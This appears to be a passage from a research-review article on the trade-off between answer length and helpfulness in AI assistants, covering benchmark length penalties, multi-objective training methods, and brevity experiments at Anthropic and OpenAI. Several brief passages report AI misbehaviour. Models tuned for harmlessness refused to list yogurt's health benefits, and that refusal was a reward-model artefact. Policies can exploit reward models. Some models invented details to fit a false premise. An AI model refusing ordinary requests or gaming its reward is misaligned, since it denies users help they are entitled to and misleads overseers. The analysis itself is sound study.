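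The answers earned some of those points by meeting criteria that doctors had written. If the grader applied the criteria correctly, deducting those points can't be justified as removing a bias. A better justification is that longer answers take more time to read, which the raw score doesn't account for. Under this rule, an extra 500 characters, or about 80 words, must add at least 2.99 points to the raw score to avoid lowering the adjusted score, so padding that adds no points lowers it.

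The charges don't look like estimates of readers' time, though. OpenAI uses a different $k$ for each version of the test:

| Version | Charge for 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |

The length penalty for 80 words is almost 20 times as large on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Consensus, although 80 words take about as long to read on either. The penalties may reflect how steeply scores rise with length on each version rather than reading time. Models already score around 95 on Consensus, so additional text can't raise the score much. The system cards cite OpenAI's paper on HealthBench Professional for the full procedure.

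Scores on the medical benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, rose with length at a similar rate. The increase of 0.058 for every 1,000 characters equals 2.9 points for every 500 on a 100-point scale. The two tests use different questions, so the match may be a coincidence. But if OpenAI estimated its penalties in a similar way, its adjustment, like theirs, deducts points for useful content.

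The rule can reward very short answers too much. Applied exactly as stated, it adds 12.0 points to a blank reply on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score is 36.6. Because the penalty rises at the same rate at every length, a model can also offset a rambling answer to one question with a very short answer to another.

### Who sets the exchange rate

Each of these corrections implies an exchange rate between length and quality. In AlpacaEval, the rate comes from GPT-4 Turbo's choices and differs from model to model. Arena uses one rate for all models, estimated from visitors' votes. It therefore applies the same correction to a request for the capital of France as to a request for a detailed history, provided the competing answers differ in length by the same proportion. In both cases, researchers then chose to set the influence of length to zero.

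Removing the influence of length does not make a ranking favor concise answers. A perfect correction of this kind would remove any votes gained through padding, so the plain and padded egg paragraphs from the first section would tie. To rank the plain paragraph higher, the correction would have to penalize length more than the voters had rewarded it.

HealthBench penalizes padding, but OpenAI chose the size of the penalty and also makes the models in the table. Doctors decided what a good answer should contain, but the system cards don't mention asking them or their patients how much extra reading an additional point is worth. A clinician between appointments might want a larger penalty than a patient who has just received a diagnosis.

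The ranking depends on the size of the length penalty but not on the 2,000-character reference length, because changing the reference would move every model's score by the same amount. GPT-5's raw score is 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's and its answers are 1,144 characters longer, so the two models tie at a penalty of 2.71 points per 500 characters. At OpenAI's penalty of 2.99, Astra leads by 0.6 points, and at 2.5 GPT-5 would lead by 0.5. Differences this small may be noise, since OpenAI believes that the best models are nearing the limit of what HealthBench can measure reliably.

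OpenAI publishes the raw scores and mean lengths alongside the adjusted scores, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with a different length penalty. For comparing the newest models, OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses. On that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has the highest raw score of the nine models, 68.2, and the shortest answers, averaging 3,185 characters, so it ranks first whether the penalty is 1.47, zero or ten.

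## Training experiments that trace the trade-off

A ranking scores each model at the answer length its developer chose. To measure how much helpfulness a model must give up for brevity, researchers train or steer the same model with many preference vectors, score its answers under each one, and plot the scores. The best results form a measured front, which approximates the Pareto front.

### How to score a front

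The usual summary of a model's helpfulness and conciseness scores is *hypervolume*, the area containing every pair of scores that lies between a fixed reference point and at least one of the model's results. With three scores per result, it is a volume. A larger hypervolume is better. Suppose a model's results, written as (helpfulness, conciseness), are (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), and the reference point is (0, 0). The first result covers a rectangle with an area of 4. The second adds a strip 3 wide and 2 high, with an area of 6, and the third adds 1, for a total of 11.

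The choice of reference point can change which model wins. Suppose a second model scores (3.4, 3.4) whatever weights it receives.

| Reference point | Model with three results | Model with one result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 5.76 |
| (0, 0) | 11 | 11.56 |
| (−1, −1) | 20 | 19.36 |

A more distant reference point gives more credit to extreme results such as (4, 1). *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which introduces Pareto-Lenient Consensus, sets the reference point at the worst scores in any of its experiments. For the two models above, that is (1, 1), so the model with one result has the larger hypervolume. Adding a third model that scored −1 on both dimensions would move the reference point and reverse their order. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) also starts from the worst scores of all the methods it compares, then subtracts a tenth of the range. Because the reference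 point depends on each study's own results, hypervolumes from different studies are not comparable.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for. The *inner product* does. It weights each result's scores by the preference vector that produced them, adds them up, and averages the sums across results. If the three results came from weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on helpfulness, the average is 3.27. If the model instead gave concise answers to users who wanted detail and detailed answers to users who wanted concision, the average would fall to 2.07, but the hypervolume would still be 11.

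Two further measures describe how evenly the results are spread, and lower is better for both. For $N$ results in $m$ dimensions, sorted along the front as $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^N$, *sparsity* is

$$\frac{1}{m(N-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\lVert \xi^j-\xi^{j+1}\rVert^2 .$$

The squared distance between neighbours is 5 in both gaps of the example, so the sparsity is 10/4, or 2.5. *Spacing* is the standard deviation of the distances from each result to its nearest neighbour, which is zero here because those distances are all equal. But a model that ignored its weights and scored (3, 3) every time would get a perfect score of zero on both measures, so neither means much without the hypervolume.

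Doubling every conciseness score, along with the reference point's conciseness value, doubles every hypervolume and doesn't change the models' ranking. Rescaling can change the ranking under the other three measures, and a dimension with a wide scale can dominate them.

### Panacea and Rewarded Soups

Zhong and colleagues designed Panacea to let a single model accept any preference vector. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the matrix $W_0$. Panacea leaves that matrix fixed and adds a small correction:

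$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} s\,\lambda_i\,u_{8+i}\, v_{8+i}^{\top}.$$

Each product $u v^{\top}$ is a simple pattern of changes to the matrix, and the number in front of it, a *singular value*, sets its strength. All the patterns and the first eight singular values are learned in training and stay the same for every user. The remaining singular values are the user's weights $\lambda_i$, multiplied by a scale $s$ learned separately for each matrix. Raising the weight on conciseness from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the strength of the conciseness pattern throughout the model.

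During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random preference vector, inserts it into every layer, and adjusts the model to raise the matching weighted sum. Vectors that put all the weight on one dimension come up more often than the rest. After training, serving a new user only requires changing a few numbers.

The comparison method, from *Rewarded soups* (2023), trains a separate model for each dimension and averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user wants, such as 0.5 for the helpful model, 0.3 for the harmless model and 0.2 for the concise model. This needs only one training run per dimension. But because no model trains on a mixture of aims, the averaged model may not combine them well.

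In the test that included conciseness, Zhong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had already trained to follow instructions. They used questions from the safety-related BeaverTails collection and rewarded conciseness with their length formula. They tried 21 preference vectors, covering every combination of three weights in steps of 0.2.

| Measure | Rewarded Soups, reinforcement learning | Panacea, reinforcement learning | Rewarded Soups, DPO | Panacea, DPO |
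|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 13,519 | 17,097 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Inner product (higher is better) | 5.37 | 9.19 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 211.96 | 48.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Spacing (lower is better) | 65.15 | 65.78 | 1.98 | 2.45 |

With reinforcement learning, Panacea's hypervolume was 26% larger. A volume multiplies three improvements together, so if both regions were cubes, Panacea's would have sides only about 8% longer. With DPO, where the scores are the pairwise accuracies discussed earlier, its hypervolume was less than 4% larger.

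With reinforcement learning, Panacea did slightly worse than Rewarded Soups only on spacing. Most of the Rewarded Soups results were crowded into one corner of the plot, and crowded points can score well on spacing if they are all about equally close to their neighbours. The problem is clearer in a test on Llama 2 with only helpfulness and harmlessness, where Rewarded Soups had much better spacing (90 against Panacea's 276) and sparsity (890 against 5,333) but a lower hypervolume (519 against 840).

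The inner product is a poor measure of conciseness in this experiment. The conciseness reward can't exceed 4, and its weight averages one-third over the 21 vectors, so it can contribute at most 1.33 to Panacea's inner product of 9.19. The rest must come from helpfulness and harmlessness, whose reward models use a wider scale.

Another test varied the weights on humour, philosophy and helpfulness. Asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, the model gave the answer directly when all the weight was on helpfulness. With all the weight on philosophy, it produced musings on what lies beyond simple arithmetic. With the weight split between humour and helpfulness, its response included an imaginary superhero cape and several jokes before reaching 55. Length was not one of the weighted dimensions, but the jokes and the musings both added words.

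Zhong and colleagues also included conciseness in tests with five and ten dimensions. Panacea's hypervolume was 0.33 with five dimensions and 0.12 with ten, compared with 0.08 and 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. These scores come from the supervised measure, which has the weakness described earlier.

### Steering between helpfulness and verbosity

Panacea's three-way test includes harmlessness, which complicates it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, using only helpfulness and verbosity. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, represents a preference as a direction, which is a pair of weights for helpfulness and verbosity whose squares add up to 1. The verbosity weight can be negative. The direction (1, 0) rewards only helpfulness, while (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity.

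Suppose a reward model gives three summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* the scores below, out of 100. The last three columns show each summary's total for a given direction.

| Summary | Helpfulness | Verbosity | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70 | 65 | 70 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 60 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 14.1 |
| Short | 40 | 18 | 40 | 21.2 | 15.6 |

A different summary scores highest under each direction. Wang and colleagues trained only on directions between (1, 0), which rewards helpfulness alone, and (0.71, −0.71), which rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity with equal weight. They saw no need to reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness lengthens answers anyway.

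With SteerLM, an older method, the user sets target scores instead, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. It may be impossible to write a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that gets both scores, and the model's behaviour is then hard to predict. Using a direction avoids this problem because one of the available answers always has the highest total.

The researchers started from an early training stage of Zephyr-β, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. For each question they drew five directions, had the model write 16 answers for each, and kept the one with the highest total. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate these answers, with the direction stated in its instructions. They did this for four rounds, using a SteerLM model to write the answers in the first.

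They tested ten directions on 2,000 questions. After one round, the measured front already dominated the finished Zephyr-β, which its developers had trained with DPO from the same starting point and on the same data. By the reward model's scores, Zephyr-β could therefore have been both more helpful and less verbose. Each later round's front dominated the previous one.

When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval, the new model did about as well as Zephyr-β, not clearly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo score different answers highly. They had also used the reward model to choose the training answers, so its scores for the new model were likely to be inflated.

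Its verbosity score comes from HelpSteer, whose scale doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so a model could move along the front by cutting useful facts. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also varies the balance between helpfulness and verbosity, but it scores the answers with the same reward model, so it isn't an independent check.

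### Length in newer methods

Research papers on conflicting aims often mention conciseness in the introduction but test something else. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) use informativeness versus conciseness as their first example of conflicting aims, but the length reward in their main experiments favors longer text. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that were positive and long, a larger GPT-2 to be funny and long, and Llama 2 to be harmless and long.

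PAMA, He and Maghsudi's method, is still relevant to conciseness because of how it combines rewards. It calculates how much better than expected an answer is on each dimension, sets any negative figure to zero, and reinforces the answer by the smallest figure. An answer that beats expectations by 2 on one dimension and 0.5 on another gets 0.5, and one that gains on one dimension and loses on the other gets nothing. If the reward for length were replaced with one for brevity, this rule would favour cutting padding over cutting content. In their training curves, PAMA raised both rewards in all three cases, while a fixed weighted sum fell behind on at least one. But PAMA takes no weights from the user, so each run gives one compromise and can't trace a front.

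In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025), Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues write the reward weights into the prompt. Their algorithm, MO-ODPO, draws a set of weights, has the model write two answers, and ranks them by the weighted sum of their rewards. A DPO step then trains the model on that pair. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 with 11 weightings.

One of the two tasks Gupta and colleagues used, summarising Reddit posts, involves conciseness. A reward for factual support favoured short summaries, presumably because they make fewer claims that could be wrong, and a reward for overall quality favoured comprehensive ones. They also had another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judge summaries on quality and conciseness. To win, a method had to be better on one and no worse on the other. Across both tasks, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% above those of the methods it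 was compared with. The gains were smaller on summaries than on the other task, which balanced helpfulness against harmlessness.

The choice of weights to train on mattered a great deal. When training concentrated on extreme weights, the model for helpfulness and harmlessness learned only the two extremes and couldn't balance them. After training mostly on balanced weights, the summarization model gave about the same compromise whatever the prompt requested. A gap in a measured front can therefore come from the training schedule, even if good answers exist there.

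Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, object to the weighted sum because it can give very different answers the same total. In the earlier dripping-tap example, equal weights give 5 points to both the plumbing manual and the blank reply. A model trained on both as examples of balance would learn contradictory habits, and Gu and colleagues warn that its output may break down. ParetoHqD instead draws a line from the ideal score towards a compromise point set by the user's weights, and trains on the answers closest to that line. For equal weights in the tap example, the line runs from (10, 10) through (5, 5). The short guide, at (4, 4), lies on the line, and the other two replies are about 7 points away from it.

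To build the training set, the algorithm first takes the answers that no other answer dominates. If there are too few, it adds the answers that are undominated among the rest, and repeats this until it has enough. It then fine-tunes the model on this small set, has it write new answers, selects the best of them in the same way, and trains again. Gu and colleagues illustrate the method with helpfulness and harmlessness, so its effect on conciseness can only be inferred.

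### A repeat of the comparison

MAESTRO, a method by Lee, Cho and Park, also writes the weights into the prompt, but it chooses them during training. After each step, an algorithm shifts the training towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst. The researchers compared MAESTRO with Rewarded Soups and their own version of Panacea on BeaverTails, using Llama 2 for every method. The table gives the hypervolumes.

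| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Training cost, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 9.0 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Rewarded Soups beat Panacea on both pairs, the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues found with the same dataset and base model. The different reward models could explain some of this, and so could the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea, the largest of them 0.0001, whereas Zhong and colleagues used 0.002. Lee and colleagues' version of MO-ODPO also did badly, giving nearly the same result at every weighting, which they attribute to their own set-up rather than the method. People who develop a method usually know best how to tune it, so a win over somebody else's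 method is weak evidence that theirs is better.

The humour test comes closest to testing conciseness, because the humour classifier scores brief, casual replies higher, while the helpfulness reward is higher for thorough ones. But Lee and colleagues capped every answer at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so the test leaves out most of the lengths that people complain about.

Before this training, they also measured how strongly the rewards conflict by counting how often two reward models ranked a pair of the starting model's answers in the same order. Chance agreement would be 50%. The harmlessness and helpfulness rewards agreed on only 26% of BeaverTails pairs, and the humour and helpfulness rewards on 36%. Li and colleagues, as described earlier, found that human labels for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed or tied on about 46% of BeaverTails pairs. The two studies used different answers,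 but the gap suggests that the two qualities conflict more in the reward models' scores than in people's judgements.

For example, on a dataset of mostly ordinary requests, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals good scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalized them. Points on the front that depend on such refusals reflect a fault in the training reward model.

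For summaries, the two rewards agreed on 44% of pairs, so they were nearly unrelated, and the measured fronts were short. With a different quality reward, MAESTRO's results collapsed to a single point, and even training a separate model for each weighting spread them only slightly. The width of a front depends on how much its reward models disagree, so a wide front between helpfulness and conciseness could mean only that one model scores longer answers higher and the other scores them lower.

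### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

In the test on helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhong and colleagues trained 11 models, one per preference vector, and Panacea's single model did better. The 11 models therefore had not reached the limit of what training can do, although researchers have often assumed that this approach does. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one quality helped the single model with the other.

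*FIRM* (2025), a method for training on data spread across many devices, includes an example with a conciseness score that, like Panacea's, penalises answers longer than a threshold.

| Score | Before training | FIRM | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Helpfulness | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Harmlessness | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

All three scores rose under FIRM, so the starting model must have been well inside the front. Training with the comparison method, FedCMOO, produced very short answers but barely improved helpfulness. FIRM's answers were even shorter by this measure and more helpful, so answers this short can be more helpful than FedCMOO's results alone might suggest.

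A measured front therefore gives an upper bound on the unavoidable loss of helpfulness. If the best measured helpfulness at a conciseness of 6 is 7 out of 10, the unavoidable loss is at most 3 points, and it may be smaller because a better method might reach 8. The bound is only as reliable as the scores, since a policy that exploits its reward model can appear to do better than is really possible.

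The exchange rate, however, could move in either direction. In the egg example, the paragraph scores 2 points lower on helpfulness than the page. If a better method raised the page from 9 to 10 and left the paragraph at 7, the gap would grow to 3 points even though neither model got worse. Most of the models in these experiments have 7 billion parameters or fewer and are several years old. A stronger model might narrow the gap by fitting more of what the reader needs into a paragraph, or widen it by finding more worth saying in a page.

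## What happened when assistants were made to answer more briefly

The training experiments in the previous section mostly scored answers with reward models, which may have length biases. A more direct test is to tell an assistant to be brief, then check its answers against known facts or observe how people respond to them. Researchers have tried this on questions with clear right answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own products briefer.

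### Questions that contain a mistake

Short answers are risky when the question itself needs correcting. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing company Giskard, tested 17 models on questions built around false claims. They took the claims from satirical websites such as The Onion and from ironic forum posts, in English, French and Spanish, and asked about them as if they were serious. For example, they asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won an election. No such plan existed, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

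Each model gave about 430 answers with a neutral instruction or no instruction, and about 446 with an instruction to be brief, such as "answer in a few words". Three of the 17 models also served as judges and decided by majority vote whether each answer had repeated the false claim. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models resisted the false claims significantly less often, by up to 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, resisted them 84% of the time under neutral instructions and 64% when told to be brief. The other six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no clear difference.

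*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own summary of the results, argues that a good rebuttal needs more words than a false answer because it has to point out the false premise, explain the error and supply the right information. A model without space for all that must choose between making something up and seeming unhelpful.

That is probably part of the explanation, but a passing answer could be short. The judges accepted any answer that denied the event or said the model wasn't aware of it, so the seven-word answer "No country has announced such a plan" would have passed. The instruction may also have changed the kind of answer the models thought the user wanted. When somebody asks "which country" and wants a few words, "Italy" looks more like the expected reply than a correction does.

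A short answer also gives a model less room to catch a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, shows a user sharing some algebra for the equation $\sqrt{x+7} = x-1$, with the answer $x = 3$, and asking if it looks okay. Both the old and the new model begin by saying that it is correct. Both then substitute 3 for $x$, get $\sqrt{10}$ on one side and 2 on the other, and retract their approval. The new model then finds the error and the right solution, while the old one wrongly concludes that there is no solution. If either had stopped after its first sentence, it would have approved a wrong answer.

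The best reply to that user would still be short, because it could name the error at once. But the model has to find the error before it starts writing, which hidden reasoning allows. Le Jeune and colleagues excluded models that reason before answering and expected them to fail in different ways. Their result therefore applies to models that reason only in the visible answer, and brevity might do much less harm to a current assistant that checks the question privately first. They also didn't test an instruction such as "be brief, but correct any mistake in the question", which might have prevented some of the harm.

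### Wordy answers from uncertain models

For questions without a false premise, extra text can make an answer less accurate. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with three claims contains at least one error about 6% of the time, and one with ten claims about 18% of the time. Grok's false remark about Pluto, described earlier, was an error of this kind.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, compared concise and verbose answers from 14 models. They chose questions whose correct answers have no more than three words, told the models to answer as concisely as possible, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. They scored each answer by *recall*, the share of the correct answer's words that it contains. Adding words to an answer can never lower its recall, so the measure, if anything, favours verbose answers. The verbose answers still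 had lower recall on average in all five sets of questions.

| Questions about | Recall, concise answers | Recall, verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Long collections of documents | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| Facts placed among 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Academic subjects | 65.8% | 53.1% |

Verbose answers scored lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. Some verbose answers seem to avoid committing to an answer. One model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items. Another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear; the correct answer was bunny costumes.

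These figures don't show that cutting words would make the answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models were less certain when they wrote longer answers, so a hard question may cause both the error and the extra words. Suppose length has no effect on accuracy, and a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. If it answers 80 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones concisely, its concise answers will still be right 80% of the time and its verbose ones 50%.

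Zhang and colleagues built a system that treats a verbose answer as a warning, discards it and passes the question to a stronger model. With GPT-4o backing up Mistral 7B, the share of verbose answers to questions about research papers fell from 63.8% to 16.6%, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o alone. The system also gave better answers than choosing between the models at random for the same cost.

In this study, though, even a four-token answer counts as verbose, so the results provide little evidence about whether a page of advice is less accurate than a paragraph.

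### Telling large models to be brief

To find out whether extra words cause errors, a researcher has to change the length of answers and measure accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, did this with 115 problems on which small models, with up to 10 billion parameters, had beaten large ones. Hakim found these problems by running 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. Three small and four larger models then answered the 115 problems again under three kinds of prompt. One set no length limit, one asked for a brief response (under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension), and one asked for the final answer alone.

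With the brief prompt, the large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. The table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, so a negative figure means the large models did better.

| Test | Problems selected | Lead, no limit | Lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
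| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Hakim concludes that large models explain too much and introduce errors in doing so. On BoolQ, where brevity didn't help, the models may have needed the extra text to connect different parts of the passage. The reversals mentioned in the paper's title occurred on MMLU-STEM and GSM8K, which together supplied only 24 of the problems.

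The way Hakim chose the problems probably exaggerates the effect. On all 115, the large models had done unusually badly under the original prompt and the small models unusually well. Almost any change to the prompt changes which problems a model gets wrong, so a second attempt would tend to raise the large models' scores and lower the small models', as happened here, even if brevity had no effect. A gain of 26 points seems too large to come entirely from this, but testing another prompt that changed the wording without shortening the answers would have shown how much of it did. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to overexplain, and describes the narrowing of the gap as an upper bound.

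Hakim didn't test the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. The 26.3-point gain in accuracy on 115 problems adds about 2 points to the score on the whole set, and a 2.2-point loss on the rest would cancel it. A loss of that size is quite possible, since the length limits in the GDPO experiments lowered accuracy on hard mathematics by more than that for some models.

The models in these tests did their working in the visible response. A 50-word limit leaves room for a few steps of arithmetic, but a prompt for the answer alone leaves none. The answer-only prompt narrowed the gap further, to 7.8 points, but Hakim reports that accuracy fell for both groups, which suggests that some written working was useful. A limit on the visible answer should reduce accuracy less for a model that does its working out of view.

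### What longer answers do to readers

Shortening an answer may change how much people believe it, even if it stays just as accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

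The researchers distinguish two problems. The *calibration gap* is a disconnect between "what LLMs know and what people think they know" (Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine, 2025). The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can each tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A reader can become more confident in the answers without getting better at telling which are right.

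Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right. Readers accept 60% of its answers with short explanations and 80% with long ones, and in both cases they are no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

| Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 18 |
| Long | 56 | 24 |

Compared with the short explanations, the long ones lead readers to accept 14 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile for trivia, where accepting a wrong answer does little harm. For medical questions, the short explanations are safer if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times the benefit of accepting a right one.

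The effect on confidence also makes it more plausible that HelpSteer's raters gave some long answers higher correctness scores because of their length.

Explanations can also be improved by making them reflect how confident the model is. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues did this. Expressing doubt adds a few words but helps the reader judge how far to trust the rest. Shortening answers could even make the problem worse if it removes such phrases, which the length penalty seems to have removed in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

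Explanations can also help readers notice mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources. Without the explanation, readers would not have seen the contradiction. The experiment compared answers with and without these features, so it doesn't show how long an explanation should be.

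Both studies measured what people believed about answers to questions the researchers had chosen. They did not test whether shorter answers help people with their own tasks, which depends on what people do after reading. At 240 words a minute, cutting an answer from 300 words to 120 saves 45 seconds of reading. If a quarter of readers then need a follow-up question that takes two minutes, this adds an average of 30 seconds per reader, so the shorter answer still saves time. If half of them need one, it adds 60 seconds, and the shorter answer takes longer overall. A good trial would randomly assign people long or short answers and record reading time, follow-up questions, task completion and satisfaction.

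### Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's assistant for programmers. It works in many steps, using tools to read and edit files and run tests, and writes short messages to the user along the way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how an attempt to shorten those messages went wrong in April 2026.

Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy. The company says the wordiness made the model "smarter on hard problems" but also produced more tokens. It tried to reduce the wordiness through training, prompts and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. One line added to the system prompt limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail" and text between tool calls to 25 words.

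Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

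The original tests could easily have missed a loss of this size. If a test has 500 tasks and a model completes 70% of them, two separate runs will typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance. The drop itself could also be due to chance, particularly as the evaluation that found it was only one of several, but this is less likely because two models showed the same drop. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points.

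Removing one line of the prompt at a time is a controlled experiment, so it provides better evidence than users' complaints. Even so, the same word limits may not have the same effect elsewhere. Anthropic released them with other prompt changes and blames the combination for the decline in coding quality. Users also received a new model on the same day, so we can't tell from their reactions what the word limits did.

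Many of the complaints had nothing to do with the limits. They began in early March, and Anthropic traced them to two earlier changes as well, both of which affected hidden reasoning:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter delays. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
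- On March 26, it tried to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn instead, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The limit on words between tool calls may have done harm in a similar way. What the model writes between tool calls stays in the conversation, where the model can refer back to it as notes. If a message explains why the model ruled out one cause of a bug, cutting it may lead the model to investigate that cause again. The limit on the final response can't affect work that is already finished, though it could make the model leave out something the programmer needs to know. Anthropic reports one figure for the whole instruction, so it isn't clear whether one limit or both caused the drop.

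Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that could make the model less capable will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic withdrew the word limits but didn't say it had dropped its other ways of reducing wordiness, so the episode is evidence against those limits rather than against brevity in general.

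### OpenAI's shorter defaults

OpenAI made ChatGPT's default answers shorter on May 5, 2026, by replacing GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model. OpenAI describes the new model's responses as "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance", with fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and emoji. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model*, the new model uses about 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines.

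The new model was also more accurate. OpenAI counted 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

Part of that improvement could come from length, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If the answers to the medical, legal and financial prompts also became 30.2% shorter, and this reduced false claims in proportion, shortening would account for a 30.2% drop in them. The remaining improvement would be about 32% fewer false claims per word. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have measured length and accuracy on different prompts.

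The comparison shows that a briefer model can also be more accurate, as some of the training experiments did. It doesn't show what brevity contributed to the accuracy, because GPT-5.5 Instant is more capable in other ways. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of brevity by comparing short and long answers from the same model. OpenAI also gives no measurement, such as the number of useful facts before and after, to support the claim that the answers kept their substance.

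One of OpenAI's examples suggests that personalising answers can also make them more useful. A user in San Francisco asks which new tea place to try. The old model recommends a range of places for different tastes, while the new one uses past conversations to recommend places like the user's favourite tea house. The two replies are about the same length, but more of the new one applies to this user. An assistant with information about its user can leave out some of the text that it would otherwise include just in case, so it could also write shorter answers.

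Companies have a financial reason to prefer short answers. When OpenAI made an earlier default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, briefer in March 2026, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that shorter responses would also lower OpenAI's costs. A company's claim that users lose nothing from briefer answers therefore needs more support than an embarrassing admission like Anthropic's. Company reports are still valuable because they describe products in real use and include details that outsiders often can't see, such as the wording of a system prompt.

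### A setting for developers

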